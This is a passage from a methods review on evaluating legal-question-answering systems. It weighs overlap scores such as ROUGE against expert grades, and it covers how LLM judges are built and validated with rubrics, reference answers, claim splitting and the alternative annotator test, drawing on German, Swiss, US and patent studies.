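Patent examination offers a harder test of overlap scores because the examiner's decision is on record. In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write office actions (letters in which an examiner allows or rejects an application and gives reasons) and applicants' rebuttals for 480 US patent cases. A model's ROUGE-L score was almost uncorrelated with whether it reached the examiner's actual decision (Kendall's tau of 0.03).

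Three doctoral students in intellectual property, none of them practising examiners or attorneys, then rated 100 office actions and 100 rebuttals without knowing which model had written them. ROUGE-L correlated with their ratings at a Pearson's r of 0.17, compared with 0.68 for an LLM judge and 0.49 for a check of whether the decision was right. The students agreed with each other at 0.73, so noisy grades cannot explain ROUGE-L's weak result here, although they might for the Swiss headnotes.

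ROUGE-L also failed to match the human ratings when both were averaged for each model. Seven of the ten models had human ratings. On rebuttals, GPT-5-mini had the lowest ROUGE-L of all ten and the highest average rating from the students. Across the seven rated models, Spearman's rho between the published averages was about −0.6, so models with higher ROUGE-L tended to have lower ratings. On office actions, rho was about 0.1, and the model with the highest ROUGE-L, LLaMA 3.1 8B, had the lowest rating. Each model's average human rating is based on only about 14 texts of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that ROUGE-L could rank these systems.

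Office actions follow a fixed form, with standard headings and stock sentences for each ground of rejection. A model can reproduce the form and still reject an application that the examiner allowed, and Wang and colleagues found that the models often did this. The words a model's action shares with the examiner's come mostly from the form, and the decision takes up only a few words.

A model can also score well on ROUGE while making citation errors. In *CLERC*, Hou, Weller and colleagues (2024) gave models the text before a passage of US legal analysis and the cases the passage cites, then had them write the passage. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE scores but also hallucinated the most. Nagl describes the errors as unsupported citations. GPT-4o is now an old model, but ROUGE still works the same way.

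These results apply only partly to legal answers. Summaries of the same judgment share much of their vocabulary whatever their quality, as do answers that quote the same statute. Office actions, however, are more formulaic than most advice to clients. The finding on guiding principles probably transfers best, because a legal answer also has points to cover and can get each of them wrong.

### German case solutions and short questions

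*BenGER* tested overlap scores on legal problem-solving. The researchers wrote 15 exam-style cases in civil, criminal and public law. Participants, mostly law students, had two hours per case and wrote some solutions without AI and others with help from language models. Twelve LLM systems solved the same cases.

To check its automatic scores, *BenGER* picked three solutions for each case: one by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by an LLM system. Three graders reviewed each of these 45 solutions without knowing where it came from, giving 135 blind reviews. The author of each case also graded its solutions, but *BenGER* kept these 45 reviews separate because the author knew the intended solution. The five blind graders had roughly the training of candidates for the first state examination, so they were legally skilled but mostly not practising lawyers. They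 used the reference solution and the same ten-part, 100-point scheme as the LLM judge.

The blind graders often disagreed. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 for a single grader and 0.84 for the mean of three, so *BenGER* compared the automatic scores with the mean grade.

Three overlap scores correlated closely with that mean. The correlation was 0.70 for BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts shared sequences of words, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR. The results were almost the same for the human-written and the LLM-written solutions taken separately. Sentence embeddings, which turn each whole text into a single vector and compare the two, reached only 0.32, but on just 22 of the 45 solutions. On the same 22, MoverScore, which compares the vectors of individual words, reached 0.85. One way of comparing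 meanings therefore did badly on a small sample, which doesn't show that counting words works better than comparing meanings.

*BenGER* also compared ROUGE with its LLM judge on thousands of other texts. The judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the blind graders' mean on human-written solutions, so the judge is an imperfect substitute for the graders. The table gives the correlations for single texts.

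| Texts | Compared with | Number | ROUGE | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation solutions | blind human grades | 45 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| LLM solutions to the same 15 cases | LLM judge | 180 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| LLM solutions to exam cases from a law journal | LLM judge | 6,959 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Human solutions without AI | LLM judge | 65 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Human solutions with AI | LLM judge | 155 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
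| LLM answers to short doctrinal questions | LLM judge | 6,365 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Agreement was higher for whole systems. On the 15 cases, the twelve systems' rankings by average ROUGE and by the judge had a rank correlation of 0.88.

The last row of the table matters most for legal question answering. The doctrinal questions describe a short situation and ask for a yes or no with a brief reason. The systems' average answer lengths ranged from 49 to 167 words, much closer to what a client or tenant receives than a 1,500-word solution. On these questions, ROUGE could no longer rank the systems. Its rank correlation with the judge's scores, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.1. Its rank correlation with how often the systems' yes or no was right, which doesn't depend on the judge, is about zero. Llama 4 had the highest ROUGE but the ninth-highest score from the judge,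 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ROUGE and the third-highest score. Sonnet also wrote the longest answers, which fits the length penalty described above.

There is little other evidence on legal question answering, because the Colombian benchmark also used LLM judges as its reference standard and the short answers in *CUS-QA* were not about law.

### Why overlap worked on the case solutions

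*BenGER* attributes the strong correlations to the style of German exam writing. Each step of a case solution has a fixed form, similar to IRAC, and good solutions cite the same statutes, so they share many phrases with the reference solution.

Formulaic writing can't be the whole explanation, because patent office actions are at least as formulaic and overlap failed on them. A template that every text follows adds the same amount to every score, so it can't separate strong texts from weak ones. It helps only if weaker writers fail to follow it and graders mark them down for that, as German graders do. In *BenGER*'s scheme, 10 of the 100 points are for the method itself and another 10 are for the choice of legal basis. Even so, the solutions shared fewer phrases with the reference than this explanation suggests. The best system's average ROUGE was only 0.21, and the worst system's was 0.12.

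Length explains part of the result. Llama 4 wrote about 690 words per case and came last with the judge, while the three best systems wrote between 1,350 and 2,190. Across the twelve systems, word count alone has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the judge's ranking. METEOR (0.63) and BLEU (0.69) did not do much better than that, but ROUGE (0.88) clearly did. *BenGER* reports that the correlations with the human grades shrink but don't disappear when length is held constant. Length is also partly a legitimate signal, since a short solution to a long case usually leaves out issues that earn points.

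The shared reference solution also matters, because the blind graders had the same solution that ROUGE compares answers with. *BenGER* notes that some correlation is to be expected from any valid grader under these conditions. ROUGE would probably have matched the graders less well if they had been freer to reward a different but defensible solution.

*BenGER* tried to rule out one form of this problem, that its LLM judge favours text resembling the reference. It took the judge's grade minus the human mean for each of the 45 solutions and correlated the difference with the overlap scores. The correlations were −0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR, so the judge gave high-overlap solutions less credit than the humans did. This is reassuring about the judge, but the humans may themselves have favoured solutions that read like the reference. Part of the effect may also arise because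 the judge avoids extreme grades, which would lead it to underrate good solutions whether or not they overlap with the reference. Its averages for the twelve systems ran from 38 to 69 points, while the human averages for the few solutions they graded ran from 20 to 78.

The wide range of quality probably contributed most to the agreement. The 45 solutions came from weak and strong LLM systems and from people working with and without AI. It's much easier to agree that a 20-point solution is worse than a 78-point one than to agree on the order of two that both deserve about 65. The table supports this. ROUGE's correlation with the judge was 0.37 for people working with AI, whom the judge passed 88% of the time, and 0.61 for people working without it, whom the judge passed 52% of the time. Human graders also agreed less on solutions written with AI, where a single grader's ICC was 0.46, than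 on those written without it, where it was 0.71.

Finally, the sample is small. With 45 solutions, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.81, and the true uncertainty is greater because the solutions come from only 15 cases. The results are good evidence of a moderate positive correlation, but not of how BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR rank against each other.

Together with the guiding principles, these results suggest that ROUGE mainly measures how much of the expected solution a text covers. In a long exam case, covering the expected issues earns a large share of the points, so ROUGE correlates with the grades. A short answer has little to cover, and its grade depends on whether the one decisive point is right.

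### Ranking systems and accepting single answers

Overlap scores can therefore give a usable rough ranking of systems under fairly narrow conditions. The answers need to be long and cover many expected points. The systems need to differ widely in quality, and none should have trained on texts like the references. The test also needs many questions, each with one broadly agreed way of solving it. The German case solutions met most of these conditions, but the Swiss comparison mixed models that had trained on such texts with models that had not, and the doctrinal questions were short.

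Even then, overlap scores can put systems with similar scores in the wrong order. On *BenGER*'s 15 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a slightly higher average ROUGE than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.182 against 0.180), but all six LLM judges in the study rated Sonnet higher, by 10 to 22 points out of 100. *BenGER* also concludes that a leaderboard built on such scores would keep the broad tiers but disagree about the order in the middle. ROUGE might correctly separate a very good system from a very poor one, but a firm probably would not need a benchmark to do that.

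Overlap scores are worse at estimating how often a system is right, because the same score can correspond to different pass rates on different tasks. Sonnet 4.6 on the law-journal cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the doctrinal questions both averaged a ROUGE of 0.164, but the judge passed 50% of Sonnet's solutions and 87% of Gemini's answers. No fixed ROUGE value corresponds to a pass, so a developer would need expert grades on the same task to interpret a score.

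Deciding whether to accept a single answer is the most demanding use of an overlap score. Suppose that the grades of a set of case solutions have a standard deviation of 20 points, that ROUGE correlates with them at 0.7, and that the pass mark is 50. Among solutions for which ROUGE predicts a grade of 65, the actual grades still have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 14 points. If those grades are roughly normally distributed, about one in seven is below 50 and would be a false pass.

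That calculation uses the strongest agreement any of these studies found for ROUGE on single texts. With the correlation of 0.25 from the short doctrinal questions, the standard deviation falls only from 20 points to 19.4, so knowing the ROUGE score barely helps the firm judge the answer it is about to send.

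## How an LLM judge grades a legal answer

Unlike a word count, an LLM judge can detect that "may" reverses a rule. But how well it grades depends heavily on what the prompt gives it to compare the answer with. On 16 German exam scripts, one model's agreement with the examiner rose from a weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.79 when researchers added the examiner's instructions, point scheme and sample solution to a bare prompt. Other designs compare the answer with the model's own knowledge, a source text, a reference answer or a second answer.

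### One grading call

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, a study from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, publish the prompt of a judge that gives each legal answer a single score. A call works like this:

1. A program fills a template with the question, the documents that the system's search returned, the reference answer and the answer under review.
2. The template defines a scale from 0 ("irrelevant") to 4 ("excellent"). A 2 is a partly correct answer with noticeable gaps or small errors. Only an answer that contains everything the reference marks as required can get a 4.
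3. The template shows a few answers that already have grades, so that the judge can calibrate.
4. The judge writes out its reasoning. It works through the question, the reference and the answer, compares them, and labels the problems it finds. The labels include "wrong jurisdiction", "missing information" and "misattribution", which means that a cited source does not support the statement.
5. The judge ends with a number and a short justification in JSON, a format with named fields.
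6. The program reads the number from the score field.

Suppose the answer to the New York deposit question says that the landlords may keep the $4,561.48 because they emailed an itemized list. The judge should note that the answer omits the fourteen-day deadline and reaches the opposite conclusion from the reference, then return a grade of 0 or 1. The benchmark's average uses only the grade, and the judge's reasons are mainly useful to a lawyer who later wants to check it.

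The judge writes its reasoning before the score because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the score came first, it could not depend on the analysis, and the reasoning could only justify a grade already given.

The last step can also fail, because a judge's output may not contain a readable score. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used 27 models to grade German law exams and allowed up to 20 retries when a model's output did not have the expected format. Saul-7B-Instruct, a model adapted to legal text, often failed to produce that format at all. A developer has to decide how to treat an answer with no readable score, since leaving it out and counting it as zero give different averages.

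### General criteria and no reference

The simplest design gives the judge a question, an answer and a general instruction, such as to grade for correctness and completeness. No expert has to write anything, but the judge has to work out the correct answer itself. If it wrongly applies a thirty-day deadline for a New York landlord to send the statement, it will treat a statement sent after twenty days as timely and accept the wrong answer.

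Krumdick and colleagues studied this dependence in *No Free Labels* (2025). According to Nagl's summary, judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. So the judge is least reliable on hard questions, where a firm most needs a check. The problem is probably worse if the judge and the system under test are similar models, because they may have learned the same mistake.

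An early German study found almost no agreement between LLM and human grades. Wendlinger and colleagues had two open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, grade students' take-home solutions to a criminal-law case, using prompts that contained examples but no sample solution or rubric. The best correlation with the human grades was about 0.06, and some correlations were negative. Asking for partial credit, adding up partial scores and prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not help, and the researchers concluded that the task was too complex for LLMs.

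Better models alone helped only a little when Al Zubaer and colleagues later gave the same 71 scripts to newer models, with a prompt that specified little more than the 18-point scale and the output format. Of the 27 models, 23 still had a weighted kappa below 0.1. The other four, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached between 0.16 and 0.31.

Grading is difficult partly because the model also has to infer the grading standard. The German scale goes up to 18, but examiners almost never give 16 or more, and these scripts averaged 7.4. A general instruction to grade a solution does not specify how good an answer must be to earn a 7, or which of a dozen legal issues earn most of the points.

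Giving an LLM judge the relevant law makes up for some of its gaps in legal knowledge. *Retrieval-based Evaluation for LLMs* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this early with a method called Eval-RAG. The test used 100 divorce questions from client consultations at a Korean law firm, each with one answer from a lawyer and two from language models. For each question, the method searched statutes, court decisions and legal-aid answers for the most relevant document and added it to the judge's prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the correlation with lawyers' grades from 0.50 to 0.59 in one grading setup and from 0.45 to 0.51 in another. With the weaker GPT-3.5, all the correlations were below 0.12, and one fell slightly when the document was added.

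One question asked whether transferring real estate in a divorce settlement triggers capital gains tax. A lawyer scored the incorrect answer, which said that it may, 4 out of 10 and the correct answer 8. GPT-4 alone gave the incorrect answer 9 and the correct one 6. When it also had a Supreme Court decision on the point, it gave the incorrect answer 6 and the correct one 9. This put the answers in the right order, but the incorrect one still scored two points higher than the lawyer had given it.

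### A reference answer

An LLM judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the answer being graded matches it on the law, which is easier than solving the question. LEXam's judge compares each answer with the professor's own solution.

Many developers use a ready-made version from Ragas, an open-source library for testing systems that look up documents before they answer. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* describes a score with two parts. A language model first sorts the statements in the answer and the reference into three groups: supported (in both), unsupported (only in the answer) and missing (only in the reference). The factual part is an F1 over these counts:

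F1 = supported / (supported + 0.5 × (unsupported + missing))

The other part is the similarity between the vectors of the two whole texts. By default, Ragas weights the factual part at 0.75 and the similarity at 0.25, but developers can change these weights. The library's documentation now treats this form of the score as a legacy interface.

Here are two answers to the deposit question, compared with a reference that makes five claims:

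| Claim in the reference | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7-108 of New York's General Obligations Law governs | says California law governs | supported |
| The landlord has fourteen days to send the statement | supported | supported |
| A landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the deposit | supported | supported |
| The landlords sent the statement on 13 August | supported | says 12 August |
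| These landlords have lost the right to the $4,561.48 | missing | missing |

Each answer has three supported claims, one unsupported claim and two missing claims, counting the correct claim that the wrong one replaced. F1 is 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 3), or 0.67. If the similarity is 0.8, the total for both answers is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.70. The scores are equal even though Answer A gives a New York tenant the wrong state's law and Answer B is only off by one day on a statement that was late either way.

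The similarity part adds little. LexFlip showed that vectors change very little when a legal rule is reversed, so similarity is unlikely to separate the two answers. It also gives points to bad answers, since one with no supported claims and a similarity of 0.8 still gets 0.20.

The score also depends on how the model splits the text into claims. If it counts "fourteen days" and "itemized statement" as two supported claims rather than one, the same answer scores 0.75 instead of 0.70.

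### Claims checked one at a time

Ragas compares claims with a reference that someone had to write, while LeMAJ, a judge for questions about contracts, checks them against the contract itself. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, a study by the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, first asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers said they compare each assertion with the contract, then look for anything the answer left out.

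LeMAJ copies this procedure in a single prompt. The model splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and tags each point as correct, incorrect, or accurate but irrelevant. It then adds the important points that the answer missed. Two scores follow from the counts:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Relevance = F1 of P and R, where P = correct / (correct + irrelevant) and R = correct / (correct + missing)

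In one example, the question is about a contract's payment terms. According to the answer, the terms follow the schedule in the statement of services, invoices are due within 45 days, and an order form may set other terms. LeMAJ tags the first two points as correct and the third as irrelevant. It also lists one point as missing, that the supplier may suspend its services if payment is late. Correctness is 2/2, precision and recall are both 2/3, and relevance is 0.67. A lawyer could object that the point about the order form is clearly relevant, because it is an exception to the payment terms. Enguehard and colleagues accept that relevance is subjective, and two legal experts who graded the same answers agreed on it only about half the time.

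The researchers tested LeMAJ on about 1,000 question-answer pairs from nine types of commercial contract, and on 150 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. The models made few mistakes on the LegalBench questions, so the researchers added 20 answers that were deliberately wrong or partly wrong. Legal experts graded every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each score correlated with the experts' grades for correctness.

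| Scorer | Robin AI's contracts | LegalBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| General correctness prompt, with the contract | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore, with a reference answer | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L, with a reference answer | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The general prompt ran on the same model as LeMAJ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and included the same contract. So splitting and tagging the answer helped, at least compared with that prompt.

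The two LeMAJ figures are harder to interpret. More than 90% of the models' answers were fully correct, so Robin AI's own data had little variation for any score to track. The 20 errors that experts planted added some variation, but they may be easier to spot than a model's own confidently worded errors. The 0.26 figure is probably closer to what a firm would see with real answers.

The researchers also rounded each score down to the nearest quarter point, so that 0.9 became 0.75, and counted how often it matched the expert's. LeMAJ matched on 88% of the LegalBench answers, but a judge that gave every answer full marks could have matched on up to 150 of the 170, which is also 88%.

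Of 212 tagging errors that the researchers examined, only 34 arose because the model and the human divided the answer differently. Most of the others were wrong verdicts on individual points. Splitting also helped the human graders agree. Two experts agreed on correctness for 88% of the 150 answers when they tagged data points, compared with 77% when they gave an overall grade.

Enguehard and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which answers a lawyer doesn't need to review, and estimate that this would cut review time by up to half on their own data. But a correlation of 0.26 is weak support for accepting individual answers based on their scores.

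Yu and colleagues split both the answer and the reference. Their data are 224 questions about US law, such as what counts as good cause for serving a complaint late in Florida. Attorney editors wrote the reference answers in two parts, "Required Information" and "Helpful Information", the latter mostly supporting cases. The judge computes two shares:

Precision = elements of the answer that the reference supports / all elements of the answer

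Recall = required criteria that the answer meets / all required criteria

Limiting recall to the required criteria partly fixes the Ragas score, since an answer loses no points for leaving out an optional case. But these criteria all still count the same.

A language model wrote the criteria from the reference answers, and experts then reviewed all 979. They left 87% unchanged and revised 12%. One criterion required the answer to cite either of two named Massachusetts cases. The experts changed it to allow any relevant case that establishes the same principle, because a lawyer who correctly cited a different case would have failed.

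Precision has the same problem, and nobody revised the references to fix it. The judge counts a correct authority as unsupported if the attorney editor did not list it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median precision was about 0.42, although the single-score judge rated 71% of its answers "excellent". Yu and colleagues therefore combine precision and recall into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight.

Each judge agreed more with experts who had graded the same way it did. For 100 answers, experts also graded criterion by criterion. The F2 scores of the judge that works this way correlated with theirs at 0.78, while the single-score judge reached only 0.35. For the answers that experts had graded as a whole, from 0 to 4, the single-score judge reached 0.59 and the criterion-by-criterion judge only 0.46. The 0.78 correlation shows that a model can apply a checklist much as a lawyer would, but not that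 the checklist captures what lawyers value in an answer. Each answer also had only one expert grader, so nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed.

### A task-specific rubric

A rubric can set in advance which parts of an answer count more than others. Suppose the deposit question is worth ten points: three for the governing statute, two each for the deadline, the forfeiture rule and the conclusion, and one for counting the days correctly. Answer A, with California law, gets 5 points and Answer B, with the wrong date, gets 7, although Ragas scored them the same.

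Rubrics also have difficulty with defensible alternative answers. If an answer argues well that the disputed money was rent and not a deposit, as in *Reyes v Scherrer*, the deadline and the forfeiture rule never come up. A judge that keeps the total at ten points penalises the answer for steps it didn't need, while a judge that rescales to the remaining points can give a short answer full marks. Nagl works through an example of this kind and concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases in advance, and that criteria should reward arguments instead of bare results.

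The most detailed test of rubrics on legal texts is Al Zubaer and colleagues' study of German exams. Research assistants graded the 71 criminal-law scripts, which were take-home papers averaging about 6,600 words. The 16 public-law scripts came from a five-hour mock exam, and the instructor who wrote the exam graded them. Each model graded every script three times under four different prompts. One prompt was bare, and the other three added the rubric, the sample solution or both. The table gives the weighted kappa between the model and human grades, with criminal law first and public law second.

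| Model | Bare prompt | Rubric | Solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |

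The increase in agreement over the bare prompt overstates the rubric's effect, because the other three prompts also contained the instructor's guidance for graders. In a cleaner comparison, between the solution alone and the solution with the rubric, adding the rubric raised agreement for 18 of the 27 models in criminal law and for 22 in public law.

The researchers also conclude that a rubric helps more than a sample solution, and that "structure, not detail" explains the results. This is true on average and for GPT-5, the strongest grader, but the evidence is weaker across individual models. The rubric alone beat the solution alone for 16 of the 27 models in criminal law and 15 in public law, only slightly more than half, although many of these models scored close to zero with either one.

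GPT-5.1 is the clearest exception. The extra material lowered its agreement in both areas of law, and its results were worst when the prompt included both additions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the versions before and after it, improved with both additions. A developer who has validated a prompt on one version therefore can't assume it will work on the next.

In public law, GPT-5's kappa of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used his rubric, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 16 scripts on one case. In an earlier study by Strecker and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.76 on the same 16 scripts with the rubric and the sample solution, compared with 0.88 here. No figure is available for agreement between human graders in criminal law, so we can't tell whether 0.60 is poor or close to the best achievable.

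Even with a kappa of 0.91, there are still large errors on individual scripts. GPT-5 gave 27% of the public-law scripts a grade at least two points too high. In criminal law, its grade was within one point of the human grade on only 42% of the scripts.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses final exams from leading US law schools. The subjects were civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, which also describes how the project began. Eric Posner, one of the professors involved, had ChatGPT grade his contracts exam months after he had graded it himself, and found that its grades correlated highly with his even though it had little guidance.

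The full study used GPT-5 to grade 205 scripts. According to Nagl, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professor's ranged across the exams from 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt, and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

Daniel Schwarcz, another member of the team, pointed out in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that professors also wrote the exams and the rubrics. Each rubric described what that professor rewards, and the study measured the judge's agreement with the same professor. A good part of the gain may come from learning one grader's preferences rather than from grading the law better. Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School article that a detailed rubric brings the model's grades closer to the professor's but constrains judgment when a student gives an unexpected answer.

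A professor graded one exam question twice. Nagl reports that the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Pairwise comparison

A pairwise judge receives the question and two answers, and says which answer is better. It does not need a scale, because the other answer serves as the standard. A program then turns many such choices into a ranking, either by counting wins or by fitting a model. A common one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each system *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

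P(system *i* beats system *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The program picks the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. If one system beats another in three out of four comparisons, their strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Comparing answers in pairs takes many more calls than grading them individually. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so comparing all of them on 200 questions takes 9,000 judgments, while grading each answer once takes 2,000. Developers often double the number of comparisons by showing each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

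A pairwise judge only compares answers with each other. If every system misses the fourteen-day deadline, the judge will still name a winner, so the method suits rankings but cannot estimate how often a system is right or show whether an answer is safe to send.

### Where extra structure added nothing

The studies of splitting and rubrics changed both the information the judge receives about the expected answer and the required form of its verdict. In like-for-like comparisons, the gains came mostly from changing the information.

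Cope and colleagues tested whether asking the model for more detailed output improved its agreement with the professor. They put the professor's rubric in the prompt and asked for a separate score on each element of the rubric in one version, and for pairwise comparisons in another. According to Nagl, neither version agreed better with the professor than one overall score did. Agreement was highest with the most detailed rubric.

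Research outside law has found the same. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five ways of scoring single answers, using five language models and four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the judge one rubric worked better than the more elaborate methods, including one that split the grade into separate criteria.

LeMAJ's clear gain from splitting the answer does not contradict this, because its baseline was a general prompt, not a rubric. Splitting forced the model to check every assertion against the contract, and a good rubric would have done the same. Asking for a verdict on each criterion is still useful because a lawyer can see which one the judge got wrong, but it uses more tokens and is unlikely to improve agreement.

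More detailed rubrics can also make grading worse. Nagl cites studies from other fields in which judges agreed less with humans when a language model had elaborated the experts' rubrics, or when each criterion had several levels instead of a yes or no. Rubrics written entirely by a model also did worse than expert ones. The criteria that Yu and colleagues generated did better, but they came from reference answers that attorneys had already divided into required and optional parts.

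Combining several judges helped in some settings. Al Zubaer and colleagues grouped open models in threes and took either the median or the lowest of the three grades. With the rubric and the solution, a trio of smaller models reached 0.49 in criminal law, compared with 0.34 for its best member alone. With the bare prompt, the same trio showed no gain, so combining judges did not make up for missing information. The median worked better for the large models and the lowest grade for the small ones. The researchers compared the two rules on the same scripts they used to report the results, so a developer who picks a rule this way should expect a smaller gain on new scripts.

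## How closely LLM judges agree with lawyers

In a few studies, unlike the one on German criminal-law scripts, several legal experts graded the same answers, so we can compare the LLM judge's disagreements with the experts to the experts' disagreements with each other. LLM judges' grades are often about as close to an expert's as another expert's would be. This is partly because legal experts disagree a good deal. A judge can also meet this standard while its scores are far too low or too high.

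### Three Swiss experts and the alternative annotator test

The strongest result in favour of LLM judges comes from LEXam, the benchmark of Zurich law exams. Fan and colleagues drew 50 exam questions at random, each with an answer from a language model, and three Swiss legal experts independently graded all 50 answers. Each expert had a master's degree in law, had finished or was working on a doctorate, and spent about ten hours grading.

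They graded each answer from 0 to 10 by how much of the professor's model solution it matched. An answer with about half of the relevant content got 5. They deducted points for errors in proportion to their severity, but not for extra content that was legally sound.

Even with these instructions, two experts' grades for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Their grades correlated at 0.70, but the weighted kappa, which also accounts for differences in how strictly they graded, was only 0.49. The pair whose grades correlated most (0.75) also had the largest average gap (2.14 points).

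The judge consists of three models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Each grades the answer by comparing it with the professor's solution, and the lowest of the three grades counts. Fan and colleagues used the alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) to check whether this judge could replace one of the experts.

1. Leave one expert out. The mean grade of the others becomes the standard.
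2. For each answer, measure how far the left-out expert's grade is from the standard, and how far the judge's grade is. Whoever is closer wins that answer.
3. Subtract the judge's share of wins from the expert's. The difference *d* is negative if the judge won more often.
4. Choose a cost margin ε. A judge costs far less than an expert, so a developer may accept one that is slightly worse. A one-sided significance test then checks whether *d* is below ε.
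5. Repeat the test with each expert left out in turn, and correct the p-values for running several tests.
6. Divide the number of experts the judge matched by the number of experts. The judge passes if this winning rate, ω, is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts score an answer 4, 6 and 7, and the LLM judge scores it 6. With the first expert left out, the standard is the average of the other two scores, 6.5. The first expert's score is 2.5 points from that standard and the judge's is 0.5, so the judge wins that answer.

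In LEXam, the judge was closer than the first expert on 36 of the 50 answers, closer than the second on 34 and closer than the third on 37. For the first expert, *d* is 14/50 − 36/50, or −0.44. Fan and colleagues set ε at 0, which makes no allowance for the judge's lower cost. Even so, the judge was closer significantly more often than each expert, so ω was 1.

The result probably overstates agreement somewhat. Fan and colleagues compared twelve judges on these 50 answers and then chose the cheapest combination that matched all three experts, which tends to inflate its score. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched all three experts on their own, though, so the finding doesn't depend on that one combination. The experts also co-wrote the paper and had seen the judge's prompt, which may have made their grading more like the judge's. They graded how well each answer matched a written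 solution, so LEXam is good evidence that a judge can apply a reference answer as a lawyer would, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a sound answer the professor didn't foresee.

The test is also easier to pass when the experts disagree. Fan and colleagues tried a judge that gives every answer the same grade. A constant grade of 3 or 4 came closer to the standard than the left-out expert about 51% of the time. It failed the test only because 50 answers are too few. With the same share of wins and a margin of 0.15, it would pass on 200. LEXam's actual judge won 71% of the time. A developer who reports a pass should also report how often a constant grade wins.

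The margin can also decide the outcome. A judge made of only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B won 61% of the time. It matched none of the three experts at a margin of 0 and all of them at 0.15.

### German case solutions by people and by models

BenGER's 45 case solutions, each with three blind reviews, allow the same kind of comparison on much longer texts. The grades of its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' mean grade by an average of 10.8 points out of 100. A fourth reviewer like these three would probably have differed from it by more, about 13 points on average. This estimate assumes that the grades are roughly normal, in which case the average gap of 23.9 points between the reviewers' highest and lowest grades implies a standard deviation of about 14 points.

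The judge also has a lower average error because it tends to avoid extreme grades, which takes no legal skill. A constant grade of 3 did well in LEXam for the same reason.

On the pass-or-fail verdict, the judge's kappa with the reviewers' mean was 0.60. The judge also scored people who worked with AI 15.7 points higher than people who worked without it, close to the gap of about 14 points that the blind reviewers found in a smaller sample.

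*BenGER* also ran the alternative annotator test, with a margin of 0.15 and five blind reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini matched three of the five reviewers, so ω was 0.60 and it passed. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched two reviewers each, and the other two judges matched at most one each.

With five reviewers, ω moves in steps of 0.20, so either pass would have been a fail if the judge had won against one reviewer fewer. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so the judge could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions in a test, while Calderon recommends 50 to 100.

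On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell to 0, and the other five judges' rates also fell. The correlation with the reviewers' mean was 0.64, compared with 0.76 on human-written solutions. For the part of the grade that covers whether the result is right, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

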